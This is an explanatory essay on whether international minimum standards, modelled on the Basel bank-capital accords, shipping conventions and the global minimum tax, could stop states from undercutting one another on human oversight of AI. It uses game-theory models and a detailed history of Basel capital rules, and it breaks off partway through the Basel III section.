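# International minimum standards as a precedent for human oversight of AI

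## What is meant by a race to loosen human oversight, and by a minimum standard?

An international minimum standard is a rule that states agree not to go below, though each may be stricter. States have agreed minimum standards for bank capital, the safety of merchant ships and the tax that large companies pay, in each case partly because they feared that a state with strict rules would lose business to a state with loose ones. Artificial intelligence (AI) raises a similar fear about human oversight, meaning the arrangements that let people understand, check, override or stop an AI system's decisions or actions. Oversight costs money, so if firms can choose where to operate, a government may be tempted to require less of it than its neighbours do.

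### What human oversight consists of

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) supervises how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) defines oversight as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. It calls oversight "meaningful" only if the person's involvement improves the decisions, which rules out signing a form without reading it.

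A welfare office might use software to decide claims for housing benefit. Most claims are simple, but in a few, the income records conflict with what the claimant declared, or the claimant is in hardship that no document shows. The office can require a caseworker to read and approve each decision before the letter goes out, which specialists call having a human "in the loop". Or it can let the software send letters itself while a supervisor watches the results and steps in when something looks wrong, which puts the human "on the loop". It can also rely on review afterwards, with an auditor checking a sample of last month's decisions and correcting the bad ones. Finally, someone may have the power to shut the system down, for example on discovering that it has refused everyone who is paid weekly.

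Different people often hold the power to override a single AI output and the power to halt the whole system. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for designing oversight, gives a hospital example in which a radiologist can override a single AI reading, while a clinical lead can suspend the tool. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) calls the power to halt a whole system "stop-the-line" authority and adds that operators must be able to use it without risk of reprisal.

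Each of these forms has drawbacks. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), approval of each decision is the strongest form but also the slowest, and people start to rubber-stamp decisions when the volume is high. Monitoring keeps most of the speed but depends on people staying vigilant, which they tend not to do. Review of overall results works at almost any volume but catches harm to a particular claimant late. A sensible office would combine these forms according to the stakes, perhaps by having a person approve each refusal and auditing the other decisions. This is harder with AI agents, systems that plan and carry out long series of actions by themselves, because nobody can approve every step.

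Not everyone counts approval as oversight. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) adopts Baum and Laux's distinction between a person whose input the process needs to produce any decision, who is part of the process, and an overseer, who stands outside it and can correct its output. The broader meaning, which covers both roles, is more useful for comparing states' rules, since a government can loosen the requirements for either. The EU's AI Act, as summarised in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), requires overseers to be able to monitor for anomalies, interpret outputs, and override or disregard them. It also requires them to stay alert to automation bias, the habit of trusting an answer because a machine gave it.

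### Why a state might ask for less

Proper oversight takes staff. The EDPS checklist includes training based on known failures, a maximum workload per shift, no other duties while overseeing, and rest periods after demanding decisions. It also includes a second independent reviewer where the stakes are high and regular analysis of a sample of decision logs (for example, 10%). Oversight also takes time, and the EDPS quotes a warning from Crootof and colleagues about arrangements in which "human slowness roadblocks algorithmic speed".

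To illustrate the incentive, suppose a firm called Larkfield uses AI to decide a million claims a year for insurers around the world, and must choose between two countries to operate in. Country A requires a person to approve every decision. Country B requires only that someone check a 10% sample afterwards. Each check takes six minutes, and a reviewer works 1,600 hours and costs €40,000 a year. In country A, Larkfield needs 100,000 hours of checks a year, which takes about 63 reviewers and costs €2.5 million. In country B, it needs 10,000 hours, which takes about six reviewers and costs €250,000. Claims that arrive overnight in country A also have to wait until a reviewer starts work in the morning. Other things being equal, Larkfield would choose country B.

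If country B wrote its rule to win firms like Larkfield, it is undercutting, which means setting looser rules than other states to attract or keep business. Seeing jobs leave, country A's government might lower its own requirement to a 5% sample, and B might respond by requiring no sample at all. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, who model AI regulation as a game between governments and companies, add that companies exploit the differences between countries' rules, partly to evade the rules and partly to shape them.

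Regulatory competition occurs when states adjust their rules in response to one another's, and it can make rules stricter as well as looser. Smuha (2021), in *From a 'Race to AI' to a 'Race to AI Regulation'*, traces the idea to the economist Charles Tiebout, who in 1956 described municipalities attracting residents through their local policies. In the ideal version, competition between governments leads to the best rules, much as competition between shops is supposed to lead to the best goods.

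In the upward version, country A applies its approval rule to every claim from its own residents, wherever the firm is based. Larkfield, now in country B, has to hire reviewers for those claims, while rivals that serve only B's residents do not. Larkfield therefore lobbies B's government to impose the same requirement on every firm, and B tightens its rule towards A's. Smuha notes that this depends on country A's market being large enough to make complying with its rule worthwhile.

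Real firms also move less easily than Larkfield. Data centres need enormous power supplies, and company law and immigration rules make relocating harder. Frontier AI companies, which build the most capable general-purpose models of their time, may face a stronger barrier. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* argues that the US executive branch could, and probably would, use existing export controls to stop one from leaving. Governments can still compete for new offices and data centres.

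It is also uncertain how much strict rules harm a country's economy. Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen (2026), in *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation*, find the evidence on technology regulation mixed. They cite research covering 61 countries that found profits fell by an average of 8% at firms heavily exposed to EU markets after the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, took effect. Small technology firms fared worse, while large IT service providers showed no significant decline. These figures concern privacy rules, so they are at best a rough guide to the effects of oversight rules. But a government can loosen its rules because it believes strict ones drive firms away, even if that belief is wrong.

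Observers disagree about how far governments are already loosening AI rules in this way. Abiri's *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes policymakers worldwide giving up safety rules for fear of falling behind. But *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) reports that Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Chile are drafting comprehensive AI bills with mandatory duties.

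### What a minimum does and does not do

Suppose countries A and B agree on a minimum standard that a person must approve every refusal. If Larkfield refuses a fifth of its claims, that means 200,000 approvals, and its cost in country B rises from €250,000 to €500,000 a year. Country A may keep its stricter rule, so the difference in cost between the two countries falls only from €2.25 million to €2 million a year. But neither country can go below the standard, so country A knows how far country B can undercut it, at least on this rule.

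Full harmonisation would go further and give both countries the same rule. Oversight rules would then give Larkfield no reason to prefer one country over the other. Smuha warns that if the common rule turns out to be a mistake, every country will have made it, and none will be trying an alternative that might work better. This matters particularly for oversight because people are still working out which forms of it catch errors. A minimum standard would still let a country experiment with stricter rules.

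A maximum, by contrast, limits how strict a government may be. The United States came close to adopting one for its own states. Abiri recounts that the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation in May 2025, though it never became law. An agreement on a maximum spares firms from having to follow many different rules, but it does not stop governments from undercutting one another below the limit.

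Minimum standards have two weaknesses. The first is that states with different values may agree only on the lowest level that the least protective of them will accept, and Smuha warns that the search for agreement could even weaken existing protection. The second is displacement, in which competition moves to something the standard does not cover. Country B could fully comply with the approval rule and still offer Larkfield €250,000 a year off its electricity bill, exactly the amount the standard had added to the firm's costs.

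### Three precedents, in three legal forms

States have to put a minimum into some legal form, and in shipping, banking and tax they chose differently.

Shipowners can register a vessel in a country with which they have little other connection. The country of registration is called the flag state, and some flag states attracted owners with low fees and undemanding rules. Through the International Maritime Organization (IMO), a United Nations agency, states agreed on treaties, called conventions, that set minimum standards for how ships are built, equipped and run. The best known is the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS). A state that has only signed a treaty is a signatory. Once it ratifies the treaty, it becomes a party and is bound as soon as the treaty is in force. A state that has not accepted a given minimum standard is an outsider to it.

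The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, publishes standards for banks. It has no power to legislate, so its standards bind banks only after states write them into national law. One of these standards covers capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses. A bank that needs less capital can lend more cheaply than its foreign rivals, and states were competing over capital requirements. In 1988 the Committee set a minimum of 8% of a bank's assets, weighted by risk.

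States had been cutting company tax rates to attract multinationals' investment and profits. In 2021 more than 130 of them agreed on a minimum effective rate of 15% for large multinational groups. If one country taxes a group's profits below that rate, another can collect the difference through a top-up tax. The rules for this global minimum tax resemble model legislation, which an international body drafts for national parliaments to copy. Parliaments can ordinarily change or ignore such a text, but a state that chooses to adopt the minimum tax undertakes to follow the model rules of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries.

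Lawyers sort such instruments into "hard" and "soft" law. Erdélyi and Goldsmith (2020), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish the two by how precise the rules are, how far they legally oblige a state, and whether a third party has authority to interpret and apply them. Hard law scores high on all three. It makes promises more credible because states lose more by backing out, but states give up more freedom and the result is difficult to change. Soft law is quicker to agree, needs no ratification and is easier to adapt when circumstances change, but it puts less pressure on states to comply.

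The terms "hard law" and "soft law" can mislead. The Basel standards are not legally binding on states, but they bind a bank once its own regulator has adopted them. A treaty written in vague language may oblige a government to do very little. For human oversight of AI, the wording of a rule and its place in national law could matter as much as whether the international document is a treaty.

### The comparison with AI

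People have compared AI with these regimes since at least 2020, when Erdélyi and Goldsmith proposed an international AI organisation that would begin informally, by issuing recommendations and guidelines. One of their examples was the Basel Committee, which seems to owe its success to informality. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues addressed undercutting more directly in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023). In their view, if governments stand to gain from loosening rules that others keep, it may take an international body to encourage good practice and check who complies. They cited the bodies that set standards for shipping, aviation and combating money laundering.

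More recent papers borrow specific parts of existing international regimes. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) takes six mechanisms from Basel III, the banking rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis, and designs an AI counterpart for each. One counterpart is a safety buffer that tightens when AI capabilities surge, much as regulators can require banks to hold more capital during a credit boom. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) draws on the common standards, accident investigation and compliance audits used in shipping and aviation.

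These proposals mostly concern AI safety or AI regulation in general. Human oversight is a narrower subject and in some ways harder to check. A supervisor can calculate a bank's capital ratio and an inspector can count a ship's lifeboats, but neither can easily see whether a caseworker read a file before approving it. The Council of Europe's AI Convention, a treaty that opened for signature in September 2024, is one existing candidate for a minimum standard. Could that convention, or another instrument, stop states from undercutting one another on human oversight, as the Basel accords, the shipping conventions and the minimum tax were meant to do in their own fields?

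## Why would states that gain from looser rules agree to a minimum?

A state that loosens its rules gains most while other states stay strict. Once the others follow, it loses the advantage, and every state is left with weaker protection than it wanted. So even a government tempted to undercut its neighbours may prefer a minimum standard, if it can count on them to comply. Whether it can count on them depends mostly on what happens to a state that breaks the standard or never accepts it.

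### A game with two states

Suppose two states each choose between a strict and a loose rule on human oversight. Each state's score is the sum of the business it attracts and the protection its residents get. If both are strict, each scores 3. If both are loose, each scores 2, because neither gains business from the other and residents of both lose protection. If only one is loose, it takes business from the other and scores 4, while the strict state scores 1.

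| A state's own choice | Score if the other is strict | Score if the other is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 3 | 1 |
| Loose | 4 | 2 |
| Loose, with a penalty of 2 | 2 | 0 |

Each state scores one point more by loosening its rules, whatever the other does (4 instead of 3, or 2 instead of 1). Both therefore loosen and score 2, although they would each have scored 3 if both had stayed strict. Game theorists call this a prisoners' dilemma. A promise to stay strict doesn't solve it, because each state still gains a point by breaking the promise.

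A penalty of 2 for loose rules makes strict rules the better choice by 1, whatever the other state does. Both states would agree to this penalty in advance because it raises each one's payoff from 2 to 3, and if it works, neither incurs it.

### When only members impose the penalty

There is no world government to impose the penalty, so other states have to do it, for example by shutting a loose state's firms out of their markets. Suppose there are many small states, and only those that have accepted the minimum shut these firms out. The penalty then equals 2 times the participants' share of the market. If they make up a quarter of the market, a loose state loses 0.5, which is less than the 1 it gains by being loose. Once they make up more than half, the penalty exceeds the gain.

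If *s* is the participants' share of the market, a strict state scores 1 + 2*s*, while a loose state scores 2 + 2*s* before the penalty and 2 after it. If participants hold 30% of the market, strict states score 1.6 and loose ones 2, so members leave. At 70%, strict states score 2.4 and loose ones still score 2, so outsiders want to join. The minimum sustains itself once participants hold more than half the market. But loose rules everywhere are just as stable, so a group of states starting from nothing must somehow get past that point.

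The usual device is a clause saying that a treaty binds nobody until enough states have ratified it. A government can then ratify early without being the only strict state. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, tested this idea with a card game that students in Germany played for money in groups of five. Each group could switch to a version in which players who contributed to a common good and players who did not imposed tariffs on each other. Under one rule, a single vote switched the whole group. Under the other, the group switched only if the votes reached the tipping point, and those who had voted for the switch then had to contribute.

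When trade was worth little, all 20 groups tried the switch under the single-vote rule, but fewer than half coordinated successfully. Under the threshold rule, only three-quarters of the groups tried it, but those groups succeeded. The difference in success rates was smaller when trade was worth more. Nineteen groups then tried the switch under each rule, and 15 succeeded under the single-vote rule, compared with almost all under the threshold rule.

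The tariffs in that experiment went both ways, whereas outsiders in the simple game above don't retaliate. Retaliation makes membership less attractive, which raises the tipping point. In Barrett and Dannenberg's model, the tipping point is half the number of other countries, plus the gain from not contributing divided by twice the value of free trade with one partner (compared with a trade war). With four other players, a gain of 3 and trade worth 3, it is 2 + 0.5, so a player wants to join once three others have. If trade is worth only 1, it is 3.5, and a player wants to join only if all four others do.

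### Treaties that tipped

The economist Scott Barrett has used this reasoning to explain why some environmental treaties attracted nearly every country. His main example is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer and banned trade in them between members and non-members. As more countries joined, the market left to outsiders shrank until they had little choice but to join too (Inside Climate News, *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*). Barrett (2008) writes in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that members never had to impose the ban. The threat was believable because the ban would also have stopped production from moving to non-members. Rich countries also paid poorer countries' compliance costs, and had contributed $2.27 billion by July 2007.

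*Tipping versus Cooperating to Supply a Public Good* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2015) recounts that negotiators spent more than fifty years trying to limit the oil that tankers discharged. A limit on discharges was cheap in theory but very hard to monitor. In the 1970s they switched to regulating equipment, and MARPOL, the convention on pollution from ships, required tankers to keep their oil cargo separate from their ballast water. The equipment was expensive, but a port could see whether a tanker had it and refuse entry if not. Each port that did so made tankers without the equipment less useful, which gave others more reason to adopt the rule. Over 99% of oil now travels in line with MARPOL's specifications, according to an article by Barrett and others in Project Syndicate (2024).

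The 2015 paper reports an experiment that suggests one reason the switch took so long. Groups voted to play either a prisoners' dilemma, in which full cooperation would pay each player 10, or a tipping game that paid at most 8. Every group that chose the tipping game cooperated fully, but only half the groups ever chose it, because the others kept hoping for 10. One typical player recommended the dilemma to future participants and wished them "a more cooperative group than the one I had".

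Tipping has its own drawback, though. A treaty has to attract members, make them comply and require a real change in behaviour, and Barrett warns that pressure on one of these tends to weaken the others. States that expect penalties may ask for a weaker rule so they never face them. Tipping could bring every state into a minimum standard because the standard requires almost nothing.

### Why a low-tax country might want a minimum

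The states in the game above are all alike. In practice, a small country often undercuts a large one to attract its business, and it is less obvious why the small country would want to stop. *Jeux Sans Frontieres* (Kanbur and Keen, 1993) models two countries of different sizes whose shoppers can cross the border to buy where the tax is lower. Each government sets its rate to raise as much revenue as possible, given the other's rate. The small country chooses the lower rate because it has few shoppers at home and many to attract from abroad.

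Kanbur and Keen found that the small country loses if both countries adopt any single rate between the two they had chosen, but that both gain from any minimum in that range. When a minimum forces the small country to raise its rate, the large one loses fewer taxpayers and can raise its own rate too. The gap between the rates therefore shrinks by less than the small country's increase, so the small country keeps much of its foreign business while taxing it more heavily.

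*Pareto-Improving Minimum Corporate Taxation* (Hebous and Keen, 2022) adapted the model to companies that shift profits on paper. Suppose companies earn €1 billion in the large country and €250 million in the small one, and each percentage point of difference in tax rates moves 2.5% of the large country's profits to the small one. Under the paper's equations, without a minimum, governments that care only about revenue would set a rate of 30% in the large country and 20% in the small one.

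| | Small country's rate | Large country's rate | Small country's revenue | Large country's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 20% | 30% | €100m | €225m |
| Minimum of 24%, large country does not respond | 24% | 30% | €96m | €255m |
| Minimum of 24%, large country responds | 24% | 32% | €108m | €256m |
| Single rate of 24% | 24% | 24% | €60m | €240m |

The small country gains €8 million from the minimum only because the large country raises its rate to 32%. If the large country had stayed at 30%, the small one would have lost €4 million. A single rate would cost it €40 million, since companies would have no reason to shift profits there.

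How much a low-tax country can gain from a minimum therefore depends on how much other countries raise their own rates in response. Hebous and Keen consider a country that starts at 12.5%, which was Ireland's rate. If high-tax governments care only about revenue, the low-tax country's ideal minimum is 18.75%, and it is better off with any minimum below 25%. If those governments also give some weight to what their own companies save by shifting profits, both figures fall, in one case to 14.6% and 16.7% respectively. If they value those savings as highly as tax revenue, they don't respond and the low-tax country gains nothing. Hebous and Keen cite an estimate that advanced countries lower their rate by 0.34 to 0.67 points when the average foreign rate falls by one point, so it is plausible that they would raise it somewhat in response to a minimum.

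The result has other weaknesses. Hebous and Keen assume that governments choose their rates at the same time; if either moves first, a minimum just above the low-tax country's rate makes that country worse off. The low-tax country's incentive to break the agreement also grows as the minimum rises, which is one reason to let other countries collect a top-up tax. *International Commodity-Tax Competition and Asymmetric Producer Prices* (Yaşar, 2025) lets pre-tax prices differ between the countries and finds that a single rate can help the small country and a minimum can reduce a country's revenue. *The Global Minimum Tax, Investment Incentives and Asymmetric Tax Competition* (Chen and Sun, 2024) finds that the actual minimum tax benefits the large country, while the small one may gain or lose revenue.

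With three jurisdictions, the mix of sizes also matters. Agrawal (2023), in *Limits to Competition*, finds that a minimum raises revenue in all three if most are small. If most are large, it does so only when their sizes differ modestly. Together, these models show that a low-tax country can gain from a minimum, but not that it usually will.

### When bank regulators would accept a common standard

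Bank regulators care about safety as well as money, which makes them a closer parallel to governments deciding on AI oversight. *Competition among regulators and credit market integration* (Dell'Ariccia and Marquez, 2006) models national regulators who each want their banks to be both stable and profitable, while the banks compete across borders. *Governance and Policy Challenges* (Dell'Ariccia, 2016) explains why this leads to lax standards. A strict regulator makes foreign banking systems safer too but gets no credit for that at home, and it notices when its own banks lose business to foreign rivals.

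The alternative in the model is a common regulator that applies one standard to every country. It accounts for effects across borders but cannot adapt the rule to each country. Countries are therefore more likely to agree if their banking systems are closely linked and need similar rules. Dell'Ariccia and Marquez also find that all the countries will prefer the common standard only if it is higher than the one the strictest country had on its own. A lower common standard would force that country to loosen its rule. A minimum standard reduces this obstacle because the strictest country can keep its own rule.

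In Dell'Ariccia and Marquez's model, starting with a few willing countries is less promising. Members of a partial union become stricter and lose business to banks outside it, which makes the union harder to form. Once it exists, outsiders have less reason to join, because they already benefit from the members' safer banks. Under the Montreal Protocol, outsiders had more reason to join as membership grew, because they faced a trade ban that hurt more with each new member. The model includes no such penalty for staying out.

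### Where no minimum is needed

Sometimes states want to have the same rule. Two neighbours whose railways meet at the border want the same distance between the rails, and either would strand its own trains by changing it. They may argue about which width to choose, but once they have chosen, the agreement needs no penalty. A common format for the logs that AI systems keep could be similar. Such agreements are useful, but they are poor evidence that states would also keep to a rule that each could profit by breaking.

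In other cases a large market pulls standards up without any agreement, as when Larkfield lobbied country B to copy country A's approval rule. The political scientist David Vogel called this the "California effect" in his book *Trading Up* (1995). California set stricter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the United States, and carmakers met them to sell cars in California. In 1990 Congress raised the national standard to California's level.

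The effect works best when the state with stricter rules can test the product itself. An inspector can measure an imported car's exhaust but can't tell from the car how long the factory's employees worked. Human oversight is more like working hours, because a letter announcing a decision doesn't show whether anyone read the case file.

### What the models leave out

The simple game assumes that everyone can see who is strict. If participants catch only some violations, the expected penalty shrinks in proportion. With an 80% chance of detection, participants need more than 62.5% of the market, rather than half, for the penalty to outweigh the gain from loosening. With a 50% chance, even universal membership produces an expected penalty of only 1, which just cancels that gain. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) reach a similar conclusion about AI companies in *Both Eyes Open*. In their model,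 companies see how much effort a regulator puts into checking before they decide how safe to be, and a high enough chance of detection can lead unsafe companies to choose safety.

The tipping-point argument also leaves out power. Because the tipping point depends on market share, a few large economies could pass it on their own and force everyone else to accept a rule that suits their firms. Some scholars think the Basel accords did this by shifting costs onto foreign rivals. Barrett doubts that harsh trade penalties would work to enforce an agreement that other countries consider unfair, since the penalties may start a trade war.

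The models also assume that every state has some reason to want the agreement. Ozone loss harmed all countries, but Barrett points out that gradual climate change would leave some better off. Suppose one government cares little about human oversight and scores universal strictness at 1.5 instead of 3. It would then prefer universal looseness, which it scores at 2. Even if every other state joined and imposed the full penalty, this government would get 2 by staying loose and 1.5 by complying, so it would stay out. The others would have to raise the penalty above 2.5 or pay it to join.

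## Did the Basel accords stop states from competing on bank capital?

Since 1988 the Basel accords have set a minimum for bank capital, and the main financial centres have mostly kept to it. States continued to compete on matters that the minimum figure did not settle, such as what counted as capital and how a bank measured the risk of a loan. In the 2020s governments also began postponing the newest rules, partly because other governments had not yet adopted them.

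### What capital does for depositors

Suppose a bank has lent €100 million, of which €92 million came from depositors and €8 million, its capital, came from shareholders. If borrowers fail to repay €5 million, the shareholders lose most of their money, but the bank can still repay every depositor. If borrowers fail to repay €10 million, the bank is €2 million short, and that shortfall falls on depositors or on the public fund that guarantees deposits. With only €4 million of capital, the same €10 million loss would leave the bank €6 million short.

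Capital costs a bank more than deposits, because shareholders want a higher return for taking the risk. If they expect 12% a year and depositors expect 4%, the bank with €8 million of capital pays €4.64 million a year for its money. A bank with €4 million of capital pays €4.32 million, so it can charge borrowers 0.32 percentage points less. (The real gap is smaller, since shareholders accept a lower return from a safer bank.) A regulator who allows the lower level of capital helps its banks win business abroad, and if one of them fails, foreign creditors bear part of the loss.

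### How the 1988 accord came about

After banks failed in West Germany and New York in 1974, the central bank governors of the Group of Ten (G10), a club of rich economies, set up the Basel Committee. Capital became its main concern after August 1982, when Mexico announced that it could not pay its foreign debts. Large American banks had lent heavily to Latin America and had little capital to absorb the losses.

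The US government asked Congress for more money for the International Monetary Fund, which was lending to the debtor countries. Many members of Congress thought this amounted to rescuing the banks. Congress approved the money, but in the International Lending Supervision Act of 1983 it also told American regulators to set minimum capital levels and press other countries to strengthen theirs. American banks had complained that stricter rules at home would drive business to foreign rivals, especially Japanese banks. Japan required capital of only 4% of deposits, and its banks had captured more than a third of international lending.

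On 8 January 1987 the Federal Reserve and the Bank of England announced that they intended to adopt their own common minimum for bank capital. Foreign banks could hardly manage without access to New York and London, so other governments had to expect that the Anglo-American rule would apply to their banks anyway. The Basel Committee published a proposal that December, and the G10 governors approved it in July 1988. The Bank for International Settlements' *History of the Basel Committee* gives two aims: a more stable banking system, and an end to the competitive inequality caused by different national requirements. *The Impact of Capital Requirements on U.K. Bank Behaviour* (Ediz, Michael and Perraudin, 1998) adds that some countries also wanted to reduce the cost of their deposit guarantees.

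Together, the two largest financial centres were big enough to pass the threshold in the tipping-point model. Political scientists disagree about what persuaded everyone else. Ethan Kapstein, in *Governing the Global Economy* (1994), describes regulators torn between keeping banks safe and keeping them competitive. In his account, the debt crisis gave them a shared view of the problem, and the United States and Britain used their power to turn that view into an agreement. Beth Simmons, in *The International Politics of Harmonization* (2001), puts more weight on markets. Once the dominant centres had chosen a standard, other regulators had reason to copy it, because a bank that met it looked safer to lenders. That would help explain why around 100 countries eventually adopted the accord voluntarily.

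### The 8% rule and its weights

The 8% minimum applied to the total of a bank's assets, each multiplied by a weight for its risk. At least half of the required capital had to be "Tier 1", which is mostly shareholders' money. The rest could be "Tier 2", which included weaker forms of capital such as long-term debt that a failed bank repays only after its depositors.

| €100 million of | Weight | Weighted amount | Capital needed |
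|---|---|---|---|
| Company loans | 100% | €100m | €8m |
| Home mortgages | 50% | €50m | €4m |
| Loans to banks for under a year | 20% | €20m | €1.6m |
| Rich countries' government bonds | 0% | €0 | €0 |

The weights made the rule fairer than a flat percentage, but they were crude. A loan to a sound company carried the same weight as one to a shaky company, so a bank could earn more interest by lending to the shaky one without needing more capital. A loan to a bank in most countries outside the rich world had a weight of 100% if it lasted 13 months, but only 20% if it lasted 11. Shortening €100 million of such loans by two months therefore cut the capital requirement from €8 million to €1.6 million. *Capital Requirements and Bank Behaviour* (Jackson, Furfine and colleagues, 1999), a review of more than 130 papers for the Basel Committee, found more short-term lending to these countries than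 to equally creditworthy countries where the rule gave no such incentive.

Securitisation offered larger savings. A bank sold loans to a separate company, which paid for them by selling bonds to investors. Suppose a bank held $42 million of company loans, for which it needed $3.36 million of capital. It sold them to such a company and promised to cover the first $2 million of losses. If losses rarely exceeded $2 million, the bank had kept nearly all the risk, but its capital requirement fell to $2 million. If the separate company made the loans itself, the accord treated the bank's $2 million promise like an ordinary loan, which needed only $160,000 of capital.

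By March 1998 the ten largest American banking groups had more than $200 billion of securitised assets outstanding, excluding mortgages, equal on average to more than a quarter of their loans. Banks also securitise for other reasons, such as cheaper funding, so not all of this was an attempt to escape the capital rule. But Jackson and colleagues concluded that the practice was starting to make some banks' reported capital ratios less meaningful.

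This displacement happens within a single rule. A standard requiring a person to approve "high-risk" AI decisions would invite something similar, because the claims firm Larkfield could rearrange its work so that fewer decisions counted as high-risk.

### Did banks hold more capital?

The average ratio of capital to weighted assets at major G10 banks rose from 9.3% in 1988 to 11.2% in 1996. It rose most in countries whose banks had started near or below 8%. Banks mostly raised their ratios by adding capital rather than by lending less. Jackson and colleagues counted 96 cases, each covering one country's banks in one year. Capital increased in 92% of the cases, and capital and weighted assets both grew in 73%.

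The accord may not fully explain the rise in bank capital. Investors were demanding more capital during the same years, and a 1991 law obliged American supervisors to act when a bank's capital ratio fell below certain levels. To separate these causes, researchers compared banks close to the minimum with banks well above it. In a sample of 94 British banks, Ediz and colleagues found that those under pressure from the rule raised their ratios by 0.44 percentage points more per quarter than the others did. A similar study of 154 Swiss banks found only a very small effect. Even the British result is not conclusive, because investors would also press a weak bank to rebuild its capital. The two pressures probably reinforced each other, because a published minimum helped investors see which banks were weak.

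The spread between countries, measured by the standard deviation of their average capital ratios, fell from 1.6 percentage points in 1988 to 0.8 in 1992, then returned to 1.6 in 1996 because the strongest country had reached 13.8%. That would be disappointing if the aim were full harmonisation, but for a minimum standard the weakest country's average matters more, and it rose from 6.8% in 1988 to 8.8% in 1992 and 9.2% in 1996. Some of the improvement was cosmetic because of the way banks were using securitisation, but nobody was winning business by going below 8% on the measure that states had agreed.

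### Did Japanese banks lose their advantage?

Oatley and Nabors (1998), in *Redistributive Cooperation*, argue that American politicians wanted to satisfy voters who were angry about the debt crisis without putting American banks at a disadvantage, and that an international rule let them shift part of the cost onto foreign banks. Oatley and Nabors reject the idea that governments made the accord to solve a shared problem. In their account, other countries agreed only after the United States had used its power in financial markets to make it impossible for them to keep their old rules.

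Investors did not expect the 1988 Basel accord to hurt Japanese banks, if that was its aim. Wagster (1996), in *Impact of the 1988 Basle Accord on International Banks*, followed the share prices of 57 banks in seven countries through 18 announcements between January 1987 and July 1988. Shareholders in Japanese banks gained 31.63%, while the overall effect on banks elsewhere was not statistically significant. An earlier study that Wagster co-wrote, with fewer banks and a simpler method, had found losses for American, British and Canadian banks. Wagster argues that Japanese banks gained because the accord accepted the market share they had already won and calmed a political dispute that might have harmed them more. Share prices show only what investors expected at the time, so they can't show whether the accord changed competition in the long run.

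The same ratio might also leave banks unequal because capital can cost more in one country than in another. Jackson and colleagues cite estimates that in the 1980s shareholders' money cost American banks 12.0% a year after inflation, and Japanese banks 3.2%. At those rates, the €8 million of capital behind €100 million of company loans would cost an American bank €960,000 a year and a Japanese bank €256,000. The estimates are uncertain, but a common ratio could not remove a difference in the cost of capital.

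Japan's government could also help its banks without openly abandoning the accord's 8% minimum. The rules allowed a bank to count 45% of the unrealised gains on shares it owned as Tier 2 capital, which helped Japanese banks during the stock market boom of the 1980s but hurt them after prices collapsed. In 1998 Japan passed a land revaluation law that increased its banks' regulatory capital. *Revisiting the Level Playing Field* (Allen and Chakraborty, 2007) treats this law as a departure from the international requirements. Some Japanese banks also moved to a domestic requirement of 4%, because the accord covered only internationally active banks.

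### Basel II and the banks' own models

By the late 1990s large banks were estimating the risk of each loan themselves. Jackson explains in *Bank capital standards* that these estimates exposed a gap between the capital the accord required for some loans and the capital their risk justified, which gave banks a reason to sell those loans. The Basel Committee responded in 2004 with Basel II, which let banks with approved models use their own estimates to calculate their capital requirements.

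The bank estimates how likely its borrowers are to default within a year. A formula then gives the losses in a year so bad that it should happen only once in a thousand years, and the bank needs enough capital to cover the part of those losses above what it would normally expect. The table assumes that a bank loses 45% of the money when a borrower defaults and that loans last two and a half years. It leaves out a general 6% add-on.

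| Bank's estimate of yearly defaults | Capital needed for €100m of company loans |
|---|---|
| 1% | €7.4m |
| 0.5% | €5.6m |
| 0.25% | €4.0m |

A bank that lowers its estimate from 1% to 0.25% therefore needs little more than half as much capital for the same loans. The lower estimate may be justified, but the €3.4 million reduction in required capital also gives the bank an incentive to be optimistic. Supervisors had to approve the models, which gave states a new way to undercut one another. A government could publish the same rules as its neighbours but have its supervisors ask fewer questions, and outsiders would find this hard to notice.

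In June 2007 the British regulator allowed Northern Rock, a mortgage bank, to use internal models to calculate its capital requirement. This lowered the requirement, and in July the bank announced a larger dividend. In September its depositors queued to withdraw their savings. The immediate cause was that lenders had stopped renewing the bank's short-term funding, a danger that no capital ratio measured. More capital therefore might not have saved the bank, but it would still have made sense to keep the money rather than pay it to shareholders.

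Most American banks were still following the 1988 rules at the time of the 2008 crisis, so Basel II was not solely to blame for it. Under the 1988 rules, these banks had moved large amounts of mortgage risk into separate companies of the kind described above. States had largely kept to the agreed minimum, but it no longer measured safety very well. Under both sets of rules, banks could meet the minimum and still have too little capital to survive.

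### How Basel III tried to repair the minimum

Basel III, which the committee agreed in stages from 2010 to 2017, raised the minimum for the strongest form of capital, common equity, from 2% to 4.5% of risk-weighted assets and added a buffer of 2.5%. A bank may use up its buffer in bad times, but it must then limit dividends and bonuses until it has rebuilt the buffer. These limits tighten as the buffer shrinks, so a bank in trouble faces restrictions well before it falls below the minimum. Regulators can require up to 2.5% more during a lending boom, and the largest international banks face a further surcharge.

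Two other changes deal with the risk weights. One is the leverage ratio, which requires Tier 1 capital of at least 3% of a bank's total unweighted exposures, so a bank now needs €3 million of capital to hold €100 million of government bonds. The rule is blunt, but a bank can't reduce the requirement by arguing that an asset is safe.

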